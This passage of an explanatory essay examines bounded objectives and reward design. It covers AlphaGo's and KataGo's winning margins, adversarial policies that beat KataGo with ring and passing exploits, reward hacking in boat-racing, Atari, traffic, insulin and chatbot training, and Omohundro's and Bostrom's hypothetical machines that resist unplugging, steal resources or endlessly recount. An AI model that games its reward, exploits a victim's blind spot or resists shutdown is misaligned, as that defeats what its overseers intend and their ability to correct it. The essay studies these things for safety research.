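Wu's later work on an old Go puzzle made the margin matter in another way. The 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, asks for the best result both sides can force, which requires exact play down to the last point. A blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, describes a week of extra training on the problem. Wu repeatedly reset the komi to the value KataGo then evaluated as fair, so that a single point would often decide who won. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points. KataGo found new moves, and its evaluation shifted to favour White by 1 or 2 points. KataGo still had its smaller reward for points, but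 with the komi set this way, winning also required exact play.

Scoring also affects how a program plays when it is losing. According to Jane Street, programs trained only on wins and losses play extremely badly once they are far behind, because every move looks almost certain to lose and they have no basis for choosing the least bad one. KataGo can still try to lose by less, so it plays sensibly at a large handicap.

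This might explain why, as Shin noticed, KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. Suppose KataGo expects to lose by 10 points and has two options. A solid move loses by 5 for certain, while a gamble wins by half a point one time in ten and otherwise loses by 30. A program scored only on winning would gamble. Under the formula above, the solid move scores −0.93 and the gamble −0.97, so KataGo should choose the solid move and lose. This explanation assumes the match used settings like those of the 2019 training run. KataGo also learns by playing an equal opponent, so its training gives little reward for traps that only a human would fall into.

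### Three readings of the half point

Yudkowsky read the missing lead in AlphaGo's 2016 games as a case of edge instantiation. The half-point win over Ke Jie seems to fit that description even better, because it lies exactly on the border between winning and losing, but edge instantiation is a weak explanation for it. AlphaGo's reward is the same for every win, so nothing in the reward favours a half-point win over an equally safe 10-point win. A close game can also easily end with a half-point margin, because few other close margins are possible. Wu notes that the difference in points at the end of a game normally changes in steps of two, so with a komi of 7.5, White's possible winning margins are usually 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on.

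The margin matters during the game even though the reward ignores it, so a second reading, in which the program simply lets the margin drift, is only nearly right. A 10-point lead with a hundred moves to go protects against mistakes, which gives the program a reason to build one. Later it can give up some of those points for simpler positions, and once the result is certain, extra points add nothing to its reward. This predicts that AlphaGo's margins should vary with the opponent and the position, and that they should shrink late in games it is winning.

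After game 4 against Lee, Yudkowsky raised a third possibility, that near-even games might be a quirk of the tree search. The search compares moves by their estimated chance of winning. When ten moves all win about 99% of the time, the differences between them may be smaller than the errors in the estimates. The program may then choose a slightly worse move that loses 3 points, because it happened to look as good as the others. That could produce a narrow win without the program trading points for safety.

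One way to separate the second and third readings is to keep the search and change the reward. KataGo uses the same general kind of search as AlphaGo but adds a reward for points, which clearly changes how it plays when behind. This suggests that the search isn't the whole explanation. However, the evidence comes from losing positions, and the claim that KataGo should also win by more is based on the reward formula. The two readings also overlap, because errors in the estimates can lose points without penalty only if the reward ignores points.

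The second reading therefore seems the best, though the third seems to explain part of the result. A single half-point game can't show how much each contributed. KataGo can estimate the lead in points at any stage of a game, so researchers could also use it to test Yudkowsky's original suspicion that Lee was already losing while the board looked even. On any of the three readings, AlphaGo won an ordinary game of Go by a small margin, as strong human players often do.

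### A strange way to win without being good at Go

Game 4 showed that a strange move can be a blunder, but a strange move can also win and still be poor Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They called the program an *adversary* and KataGo its *victim*.

The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. The team could query that network about any position but could not see its weights. An untrained adversary would never beat KataGo at full strength and so would have little to learn from, so the team started it against early, weaker versions and moved it to a stronger one each time it began to win.

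The adversary first exploited the rules for ending a game. After the team blocked this, the adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

A program's *visits* are the positions its search examines for each move. KataGo is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary used 600 visits per move and took about 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo.

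The Elo formula assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength against everyone. Under that assumption, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is itself far above every professional. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, so the assumption fails here. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even beat it after giving it nine extra stones. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes him as an amateur and reports that other enthusiasts have since beaten several strong programs in the same way.

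KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Practice on known attacks.** The KataGo network of May 2024 had practised on many more ring positions. A new adversary that built larger, longer rings beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Against an earlier network from December 2023, another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing.
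- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The team trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh one won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* adds that this second figure drops to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did help when KataGo could search more.
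- **A different kind of neural network.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with a vision transformer. The ring attack worked against that too.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They write that the variations on the ring are hardly different to a human and no harder to defend against.

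Someone who saw only the adversary's wins over KataGo might have called its play too deep for humans to follow, as some did with AlphaGo's. So the test for Claim 1 of the argument should be whether an unusual move is good against other capable opponents, as well as whether it led to a win. Move 37 does well on this test, since players adopted ideas from it, but the adversary's moves do badly. The results were ordinary in both cases, with one player winning and the other losing.

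### How unusual AlphaGo's moves usually were

Move 37 is famous because it was the strangest good move that commentators could find in the match, so it is a poor guide to how AlphaGo normally played. A move with a surprisal of 13.3 bits, that is, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it, is also less rare than it sounds. If nearly all of the 250 or so legal moves in a position had that probability, a human would have about a 2.5% chance of playing one of them on a given turn. Over 106 turns, the number AlphaGo played in game 2, a human would play at most two or three such moves on average. Most of them would be mistakes, though Lee's wedge in game 4 was not.

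A better measure would be how often a strong engine and strong humans choose the same move in the same position. The 2026 match provides a little evidence. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo and Shin followed a known sequence for more than 50 moves in the second game, by which point a quarter of the board was settled. The game lasted 290 moves, so a well-prepared professional already knew over a sixth of them.

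One would expect the most agreement in a known opening, so the share found there can't be extended to the rest of the game. The sequence also came from AI play. Professionals have spent ten years learning from these programs, and a move that would have been bizarre in 2015 may now be in the textbooks. Part of this change was visible early on, when Google (2017) reported that AlphaGo rated Ke Jie's first 50 moves in their second game as virtually perfect. This rating measures the quality of the moves rather than how many matched AlphaGo's, but it shows that a human could play the opening almost perfectly by AlphaGo's standards. Anyone who claims that an engine plays inhuman moves should therefore specify which humans they mean and when those humans played.

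### Games in which the points never run out

In Go and chess, a player gains nothing more after winning. In many video games, players can keep scoring points for as long as play continues, and learning programs have ended up in some odd situations in these games.

The best-known example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, while the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but on average it scored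 about 20% more than human players.

Circling can be a better plan than finishing the race. Suppose that finishing yields 1,000 points and ends the game, while circling yields 10 points per second. After 100 seconds, circling has earned as much as finishing, and every further second puts it further ahead. A time limit caps the total but doesn't remove the incentive, because the score keeps rising until the clock stops. If only the scoring changed, to 1 point for finishing first and nothing for anything else, circling would be worth zero.

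*Back to Basics*, a 2018 paper by Patryk Chrabąszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, reports a more extreme score. They used a method that improves programs by random variation and selection to play old Atari games, including Q*bert. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours and moves on to a new level when all of them have changed. After finishing the first level, one program began hopping in what looked like a random pattern and triggered a bug. Instead of advancing to the next level, the game made the cubes blink and gave the program close to a million points before time ran out. Another program learned to jump off the pyramid so that an enemy would follow it and die. The points for the enemy earned back the lost life, so the program could repeat this indefinitely.

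These outcomes are strange even if we describe only what a player would care about, such as whether the boat finished or the level changed. Searching longer for points gave the programs no reason to return to the intended game. But unlimited points don't always have this effect. If the targets in the lagoon had not reappeared, the best plan might have been to follow the course and hit each target once. The problem arises when a repeatable action earns more points than the intended activity, which is what claim 4 of the argument requires. A game may also run out of points to award. Even a Go program that maximized only its margin would stop when it owned the whole board.

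A win-or-lose rule can produce unintended results if it defines a win poorly. A newer example is the trick that Wang and colleagues' first adversary used against KataGo. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were as good as captured and that KataGo had won easily. But the computer rules gave an empty region to a player only if the region touched none of the opponent's stones, so KataGo got nothing for most of its territory and lost. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games in this way to the adversary, which was trained with 0.13% as much compute.

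The attack works only under computer rules, so some Go players doubted that it showed a real weakness. But KataGo was trained most often under those rules, so the losses were real by its own standard. The team fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The adversary's objective was bounded throughout, so it gained nothing from a bigger win, yet it had still won in a way that most people would call losing.

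AlphaGo's results stayed ordinary because it was scored only on whether it won, and the rules defined a win the same way the players did. The boat example shows that being a game was not enough. Win-or-lose scoring removes the reward for going past success outside games too, but it still rewards making success more certain.

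## Checking what the score leaves out

AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the size of its lead, the beauty of its play, Lee's feelings or the electricity bill. Nobody could finish such a list for a real system, so claim 2, that the score leaves out things people care about, is almost always true. The second check is to list as many of these things as possible and ask whether changing each one could raise the score. For AlphaGo, changing the size of the lead could, because the program could give up points to make a win more certain.

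Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gives the usual reason to worry about what a score leaves out. It considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

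Russell's remark comes just after two premises in the copy of his text kept by AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of AI. The first is that a machine's objective may not match human values, which are hard to define precisely. The second is that a capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. The second premise matters here because resources such as money, matter and attention connect otherwise unrelated variables.

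### Why ignored variables fall

A model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, shows how this works. The owner of a website that recommends content cares equally about four things: advertising revenue *A*, the quality of engagement *B*, the diversity of the content *C* and the well-being of the community *D*. The total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, which the model represents with the constraint

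*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Because of the squares, each further unit of any one good takes more resources than the last. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the owner tells the system to maximize only *A* + *B*. Suppose the site starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

| | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Score (*A* + *B*) | Total value |
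|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Early on, cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the shared resource, and raising revenue from 1 to 2 takes only 3, so the trade also benefits the owner. Near the end, cutting the last unit of diversity frees 1 unit of the resource, which raises revenue by about 0.07.

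Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the score increases with each attribute it counts and the process settles, the ignored attributes end at their minimum. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a scored one, so the process would not have settled. How much this harms the owner depends on the minimum. With a minimum of zero, the owner ends up slightly worse off than at the start. The loss can be unlimited only if an ignored attribute can keep falling and each further fall frees something that can be used to raise the score.

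The essay *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* quotes Russell to support a broader claim that the best solution to any problem tends to lie at an extreme. Yudkowsky's note on AlphaGo makes a similar claim. This holds for linear problems such as the baker's choice between loaves and rolls. But the website's constraint is curved, so its system ends with a balanced mix of revenue and engagement. Diversity and well-being still fall to zero because they compete with the scored attributes for the same resource.

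Russell's remark doesn't hold without that competition. If diversity had its own budget, so that cutting it freed nothing, the system would have no reason to change it. Raising the score can even improve a variable that the score ignores. If happier users clicked on more adverts, well-being would rise with revenue, at least up to a point. The best value for the score may also be a moderate one. A bakery that counts only saleable loaves will still choose a medium oven temperature, because a cool oven is slow and a very hot one burns the bread. And real systems can't control every variable freely, so they may be unable to reach some extremes.

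One remedy is to make the system hold every ignored attribute at its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain, but they add that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and partly unknown. In the example, it would also block all improvement. Keeping diversity and well-being both at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, which leaves revenue and engagement at 1. The site can reach its best state, with every attribute at 5, only by giving up some diversity and well-being.

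### Scores that stop tracking the goal

Designers tend to choose a score that seems to rise and fall with what they want, rather than listing every variable. For example, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a reasonable *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, revised 2025) bases its definition of *reward hacking* on this idea.

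They start from a *base policy*, which is some existing way of acting, such as ordinary human driving. It plays the part of the reference behaviour. Let *R* be the true reward and *R̃* the proxy. Subtract from each its average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation, which gives *Z* and *Z̃*. The proxy is *r*-correlated with the true reward if

E[*Z̃* · *Z*] = *r* > 0,

where the average runs over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

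The first condition excludes scores that were never sensible stand-ins for the true reward. Maximizing the negative of the true reward would give a terrible result, but not because a good proxy had broken down. Under the second condition, a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it is still better than the base policy's. Neither condition depends on how strange a policy looks, so a bizarre policy isn't hacking if it beats the base policy, and a familiar-looking one may be if it does worse.

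Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Short commutes | High average speed | Imitates a standard model of human drivers |
| Pandemic mitigation | Includes the political cost of lockdown decisions | Omits that cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose monitoring | Low health risk for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of insulin first | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
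| Chatbot training | Rating from a large reward model | Rating from a small reward model | The chatbot before this training |
| Tomato gridworld | Tomatoes watered | Tomatoes that appear watered | Good policy with 10% random moves |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the base policy did. In the traffic simulation, a computer-controlled car on a slip road stopped and never moved again. Cars on the motorway no longer had to let anyone merge, so average speed rose, while the cars stuck behind the stopped one had endless commutes. Human drivers almost never do this, so the link between speed and short commutes had never been tested in such a case.

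### Slightly less insulin

One way to prevent this is to penalize the system during training for departing from the base policy. Chatbot developers usually penalize differences in actions, comparing the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose penalizing differences in occupancy measure, counted here for each pair of situation and action.

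They also prefer a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) − 1].

The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the chi-squared term is 999 and the logarithm is about 10 bits. The chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily.

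The next table gives the true reward for the chi-squared versions of both penalties. Each figure is the median of five training runs. Higher is better, so −47.6 is better than −72.6. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-action occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
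| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | none |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The two penalties are the same for the chatbot because its training treats a whole reply as a single action that leads to no later situations. The last column has no entry for the chatbot because the large reward model used as the true reward could itself be hacked under enough optimization.

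In the glucose simulation, the action penalty prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the base policy. The team tried 21 combinations of divergence and penalty weight for actions, and none had a median above the base policy's −72.6. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. The table shows both penalties at their best, since each figure comes from the weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way. At the heaviest weight in the glucose simulation, the occupancy penalty produced −113.3, well below the base policy.

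A pair of plots in *Correlated Proxies* shows why penalizing unusual actions works badly for insulin. People with type 1 diabetes depend on outside insulin to lower their blood sugar. Because the proxy counts the cost of insulin, one policy became more likely to give slightly less of it than the base policy would. Its doses stayed close to the usual ones, but its typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Each small shortfall leaves the patient's blood sugar a little higher, and the next dose fails to make up for it. A nurse who compared a single dose with normal practice might see nothing wrong, but a glucose reading would reveal the problem. This is the reverse of move 37, because nearly ordinary actions led to an extreme outcome.

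Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any action penalty can fail in this way. In their example, with numbers filled in for a correlation of 0.8, the true reward and the proxy are each +1 or −1 at every step, and they agree 90% of the time under the base policy. They disagree only in a good situation, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in a bad situation, where the signs are reversed. At each step in the good situation, the base policy has a 1% chance of moving to the bad one, which neither policy can leave, and a second policy has a 2% chance. With future rewards discounted by 1% per step, the second policy spends about a third less time in the good situation, so the proxy rises and the true reward falls.

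If the moves are rarer, with chances of 1 and 2 in 10,000, and the period is lengthened to match, the action penalty shrinks almost to nothing, but the second policy still spends about a third less time in the good situation. This is compatible with the rule that outcomes can't diverge more than the actions behind them, because that rule uses the total divergence over all steps, while the penalty uses the average per step.

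### What a correlation guarantees

The occupancy penalty comes with a guarantee, which Laidlaw and colleagues state as Theorem 5.1. Let *G* be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and *G̃* its gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

*G* ≥ [*G̃* − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)] / *r*,

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures.

The proof uses the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, *Z̃* − *rZ*. Under the base policy, this leftover has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − *r*². A policy can raise that average only by visiting different situations or acting differently in them, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to √((1 − *r*²) · χ²). The increase equals the proxy gain minus *r* times the true gain, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

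If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the factor √(1 − 0.64) is 0.6. With a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the second policy may still be an improvement, but the theorem doesn't rule out a loss. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8.

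If a policy restricts itself to half of what the base policy does and keeps the proportions within that half unchanged, its divergence is 1. If it restricts itself to a fifth, the divergence is 4. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so a proxy gain of 1 requires a divergence of at least 1. The first policy in the example therefore gets as much proxy reward as possible for its divergence from the base policy.

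Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case guarantee weak and derive a tighter one:

*G* ≥ *r* · *G̃* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *G̃*²).

This raises the guaranteed gain in the first case from 0.5 to 0.8 and barely changes the second, from −0.25 to −0.24. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the new one guarantees a larger gain for policies that already had a guaranteed gain, but doesn't guarantee a gain for any others. Liu and colleagues also train policies against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation, and report better worst-case results than with the occupancy penalty in five environments.

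Both theorems apply only if every action the new policy takes is one the base policy sometimes takes. A correlation measured on familiar behaviour contains no information about unprecedented actions, so no such guarantee would cover the molecular smiley faces, for example.

### Good policies can be unusual too

Staying close to familiar behaviour can also rule out good moves. If AlphaGo was certain to play move 37 and a human would have played it once in 10,000 times, the chi-squared divergence from human play at that decision was 9,999. A penalty strong enough to prevent every departure of that size would have prevented move 37, one of the best-known good moves in Go.

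Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, make this objection to occupancy penalties. Suppose a designer has three candidate policies: a safe one that serves as the reference, a good one and a hacking one. The designer ranks them by proxy reward minus λ times their distance from the safe policy. With invented numbers:

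| Policy | Proxy reward | Distance from safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0 |
| Good | 14 | 2 |
| Hacking | 30 | 4 |

The good policy beats the safe one only if 14 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the hacking policy only if 14 − 2λ > 30 − 4λ, so λ must be above 8. No weight satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy had a distance of 20, any λ between about 0.9 and 2 would work. The penalty makes the good policy score highest only when the hack is unusual enough that its added penalty outweighs its extra reward.

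Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable value of the weight λ in four small gridworlds. In each gridworld they tried two measures of distance and two ways of turning what the programs had learned into policies. This made 16 combinations, with ten training runs each. In nine combinations, no value worked for any run, and there were only two in which every run had a value that worked.

The test only ranked existing policies. Training new ones with the penalty might have found a policy that was better than the safe one without being a hack. One of the four gridworlds resembles the tomato environment in which Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues used a good policy with some random moves, so a better policy was close by, whereas Opryshko and colleagues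 used a policy that was trained in a safer version of the environment and transferred imperfectly. If this explanation is right, the objection is strongest where the reference policy leaves the most room for improvement.

Their own method tests how learning from an experience would change the program's policy, rather than how unusual the experience is. When a reward differs from what the program expected, the program simulates two short stretches of further training, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both policies by its current estimate of what is valuable and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one gridworld, the program should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. Learning from the bonus would lead to a policy that pushes the box down. The current estimate rates that policy lower, so the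 program discards the experience.

In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. But it has to start from experience that contains no hacking, because otherwise the program can't distinguish progress from cheating. In the tomato environment, it also needed a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the misleading view. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it might not have stopped the boat that circled for points, since a program that has learned to value those points will rate collecting more of them highly. Methods like this need a source of information about what people want, such as a reference policy or clean early experience.

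### When optimization gets stronger

The website's total value rose and then fell as its system pushed the score higher. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in trained AI systems. Three of the environments in *Correlated Proxies* come from 2022 work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who related reward hacking to the power of the optimizer. Opryshko and colleagues cite their work for the observation that hacking can become more common as models grow more complex.

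In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a proxy reward model on the preferences of a large "gold" reward model, which took the place of human judges. They then optimized a language model against the proxy and recorded the gold reward as the model moved away from its starting point. The gold reward at first rose in proportion to √*K*, where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting point, but later fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes and extends this experiment.

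Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of preference data changes the curve. In their model, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers used to train the proxy. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization brings no further improvement, because the comparisons contain too little information to tell the best answers from the merely good. Data helps only slowly. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, 1,000 of them allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

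This suggests a practical rule that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data. The rule may not carry over to human judges, because the gold model is only a stand-in for people. A drop in the gold model's rating also means a worse answer to a prompt, which is much less serious than the extreme outcomes in the argument about AlphaGo. Developers can slow the decline by retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback, though each round helps less, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

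Accuracy can begin to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (October 2026) tracks a legal-reasoning model during training on a proxy. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal phrasing, all of which would look normal in a lawyer's memo.

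At step 45, the logged divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007. A limit on divergence would have had to be very tight to prevent the damage, although this figure is hard to compare with figures from other experiments. If it is an average per word or word fragment, the total over a long answer would be much larger.

Selecting harder on an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of systems that generate several answers and select among them by score. Depending on the conditions, true reward could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If the proxy overstates every answer's true reward by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting harder does no damage. If it overstates only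 long answers, selecting harder will favour length, and the damage depends on how much quality the system can give up for more words.

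## Checking whether a limited goal limits the means

AlphaGo would give up points to make a win more certain. A system with a bounded objective could have the same preference outside a game, and the bound on its score would not limit how drastically it acts to make success more certain. This is the main argument against finding bounded objectives reassuring. The third check is therefore to ask what the system could gain by making success more certain, and what it would lose by trying.

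### The cauldron

The usual example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and then can't stop it. In his talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017), then head of MIRI, treats the broom as a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score.

Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so extra buckets add nothing. If the broom carries four buckets and stops, the cauldron will be full with a probability of 99.9%. The other 0.1% is the chance that, say, the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. The broom could also build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which would raise the probability to 99.99% and the expected score by 0.0009. The broom therefore builds the helpers if the score includes no penalty for doing so, and stops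 if the penalty is more than 0.0009.

A second round of helpers that removed nine-tenths of the remaining risk would add only 0.00009, and a third 0.000009. If each round subtracted 0.0001 from the score, the broom would build one round and stop, but with no deduction it would never stop, because the probability never reaches 1. This is why Soares calls such a goal open-ended even though the score has a maximum. A maximizer with "extra resources lying around" will always look for a way to use them.

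Bounding the score still helps. All the rounds together can add at most 0.001, so a penalty of 0.001 for doing anything further would stop the broom at once. If the score were one point per bucket, a thousand extra buckets would add a thousand points, and the penalty would have to be that large.

The penalty also has to cover the harm the designer wants to prevent. If the designer penalizes only electricity use, and building a round of helpers adds a penalty of 0.0001, the broom builds the first round and may flood the workshop, because the flood itself carries no penalty. Rules against particular actions have a similar weakness. A broom that may move no more than 50 kilograms could use its allowance to build helpers that have no such limit.

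### A chess robot and a million paperclips

Eight years before AlphaGo played Lee, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its designers take special care. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that the robot would try to stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

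A later version, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), specifies the goal. The robot's utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a motive to stop a person who keeps trying to unplug it, and the function does not penalize murder.

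Unlike AlphaGo, this robot doesn't have a bounded objective, since there is always another game to win. But part of the argument still holds if the robot cares about only one game. Suppose it wins 99.9% of the games it finishes and has a 2% chance of being unplugged partway through, which counts as a loss. Its chance of winning is then 0.98 × 0.999, or about 97.9%. Perfect chess would raise this by only about 0.1 percentage points, while guarding the plug would raise it by about 2. The better a robot plays, the larger the share of its remaining risk that comes from outside the game. Once the game is over, being unplugged no longer matters, unless the robot doubts that it has won.

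The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his version on that kind of doubt. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a programmer tells a machine to make a million paperclips and then stop. Bostrom argues that a reasonable machine would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected utility than halting. The machine could keep adding counting equipment indefinitely. *Superintelligence 12*, a chapter summary by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, applies the same reasoning to a goal of only ten paperclips.

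Counting doesn't make any paperclips, so it raises the expected score only if the machine would make up any shortfall it found. If the chance of a shortfall is 0.1% and a recount would catch nine out of ten shortfalls, the recount adds 0.0009 to the expected score, as much as the broom's helpers do. A deadline would end the process. If the score depends only on how many paperclips exist at noon, nothing the machine does after noon can raise it, although the machine could still do a great deal of damage before noon.

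Both stories depend on the same four assumptions.

| Assumption | Omohundro's chess robot | Bostrom's paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is about the world | It values real wins, not a high number in its own win counter | It values real paperclips, not a report that they exist |
| It knows about the world | It can foresee that losing power would end its chess | It knows that its count may be wrong and how to check it |
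| Resources and harm cost it nothing | Theft and violence don't lower its utility | Wide-ranging effects don't lower its utility |
| It maximizes consistently | It takes any action that raises expected utility | It acts on any gain in probability, however small |

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions, so neither predicts how every machine with a simple goal will behave. Omohundro's abstract describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom exempts machines with a special kind of motivation, and those whose goal includes a penalty for very wide-ranging effects.

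Bostrom claims more generally that certain things, such as resources, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of this claim to argue that AI systems will seek power. The cauldron example gives one reason for caution, since an increase of 0.0009 fits the claim but is too small to outweigh even a modest drawback. To predict what a system will do, we need to know how large the gain is, as well as whether there is one.

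### Accepting any plan that is good enough

One proposed remedy is to replace the maximizer with a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that meets a threshold. If the threshold is a 99% chance of a full cauldron, four buckets are enough and the broom doesn't need helpers. However, a plan that floods the workshop also meets the threshold, so a satisficer has no reason to reject it, even though it has no reason to seek it out.

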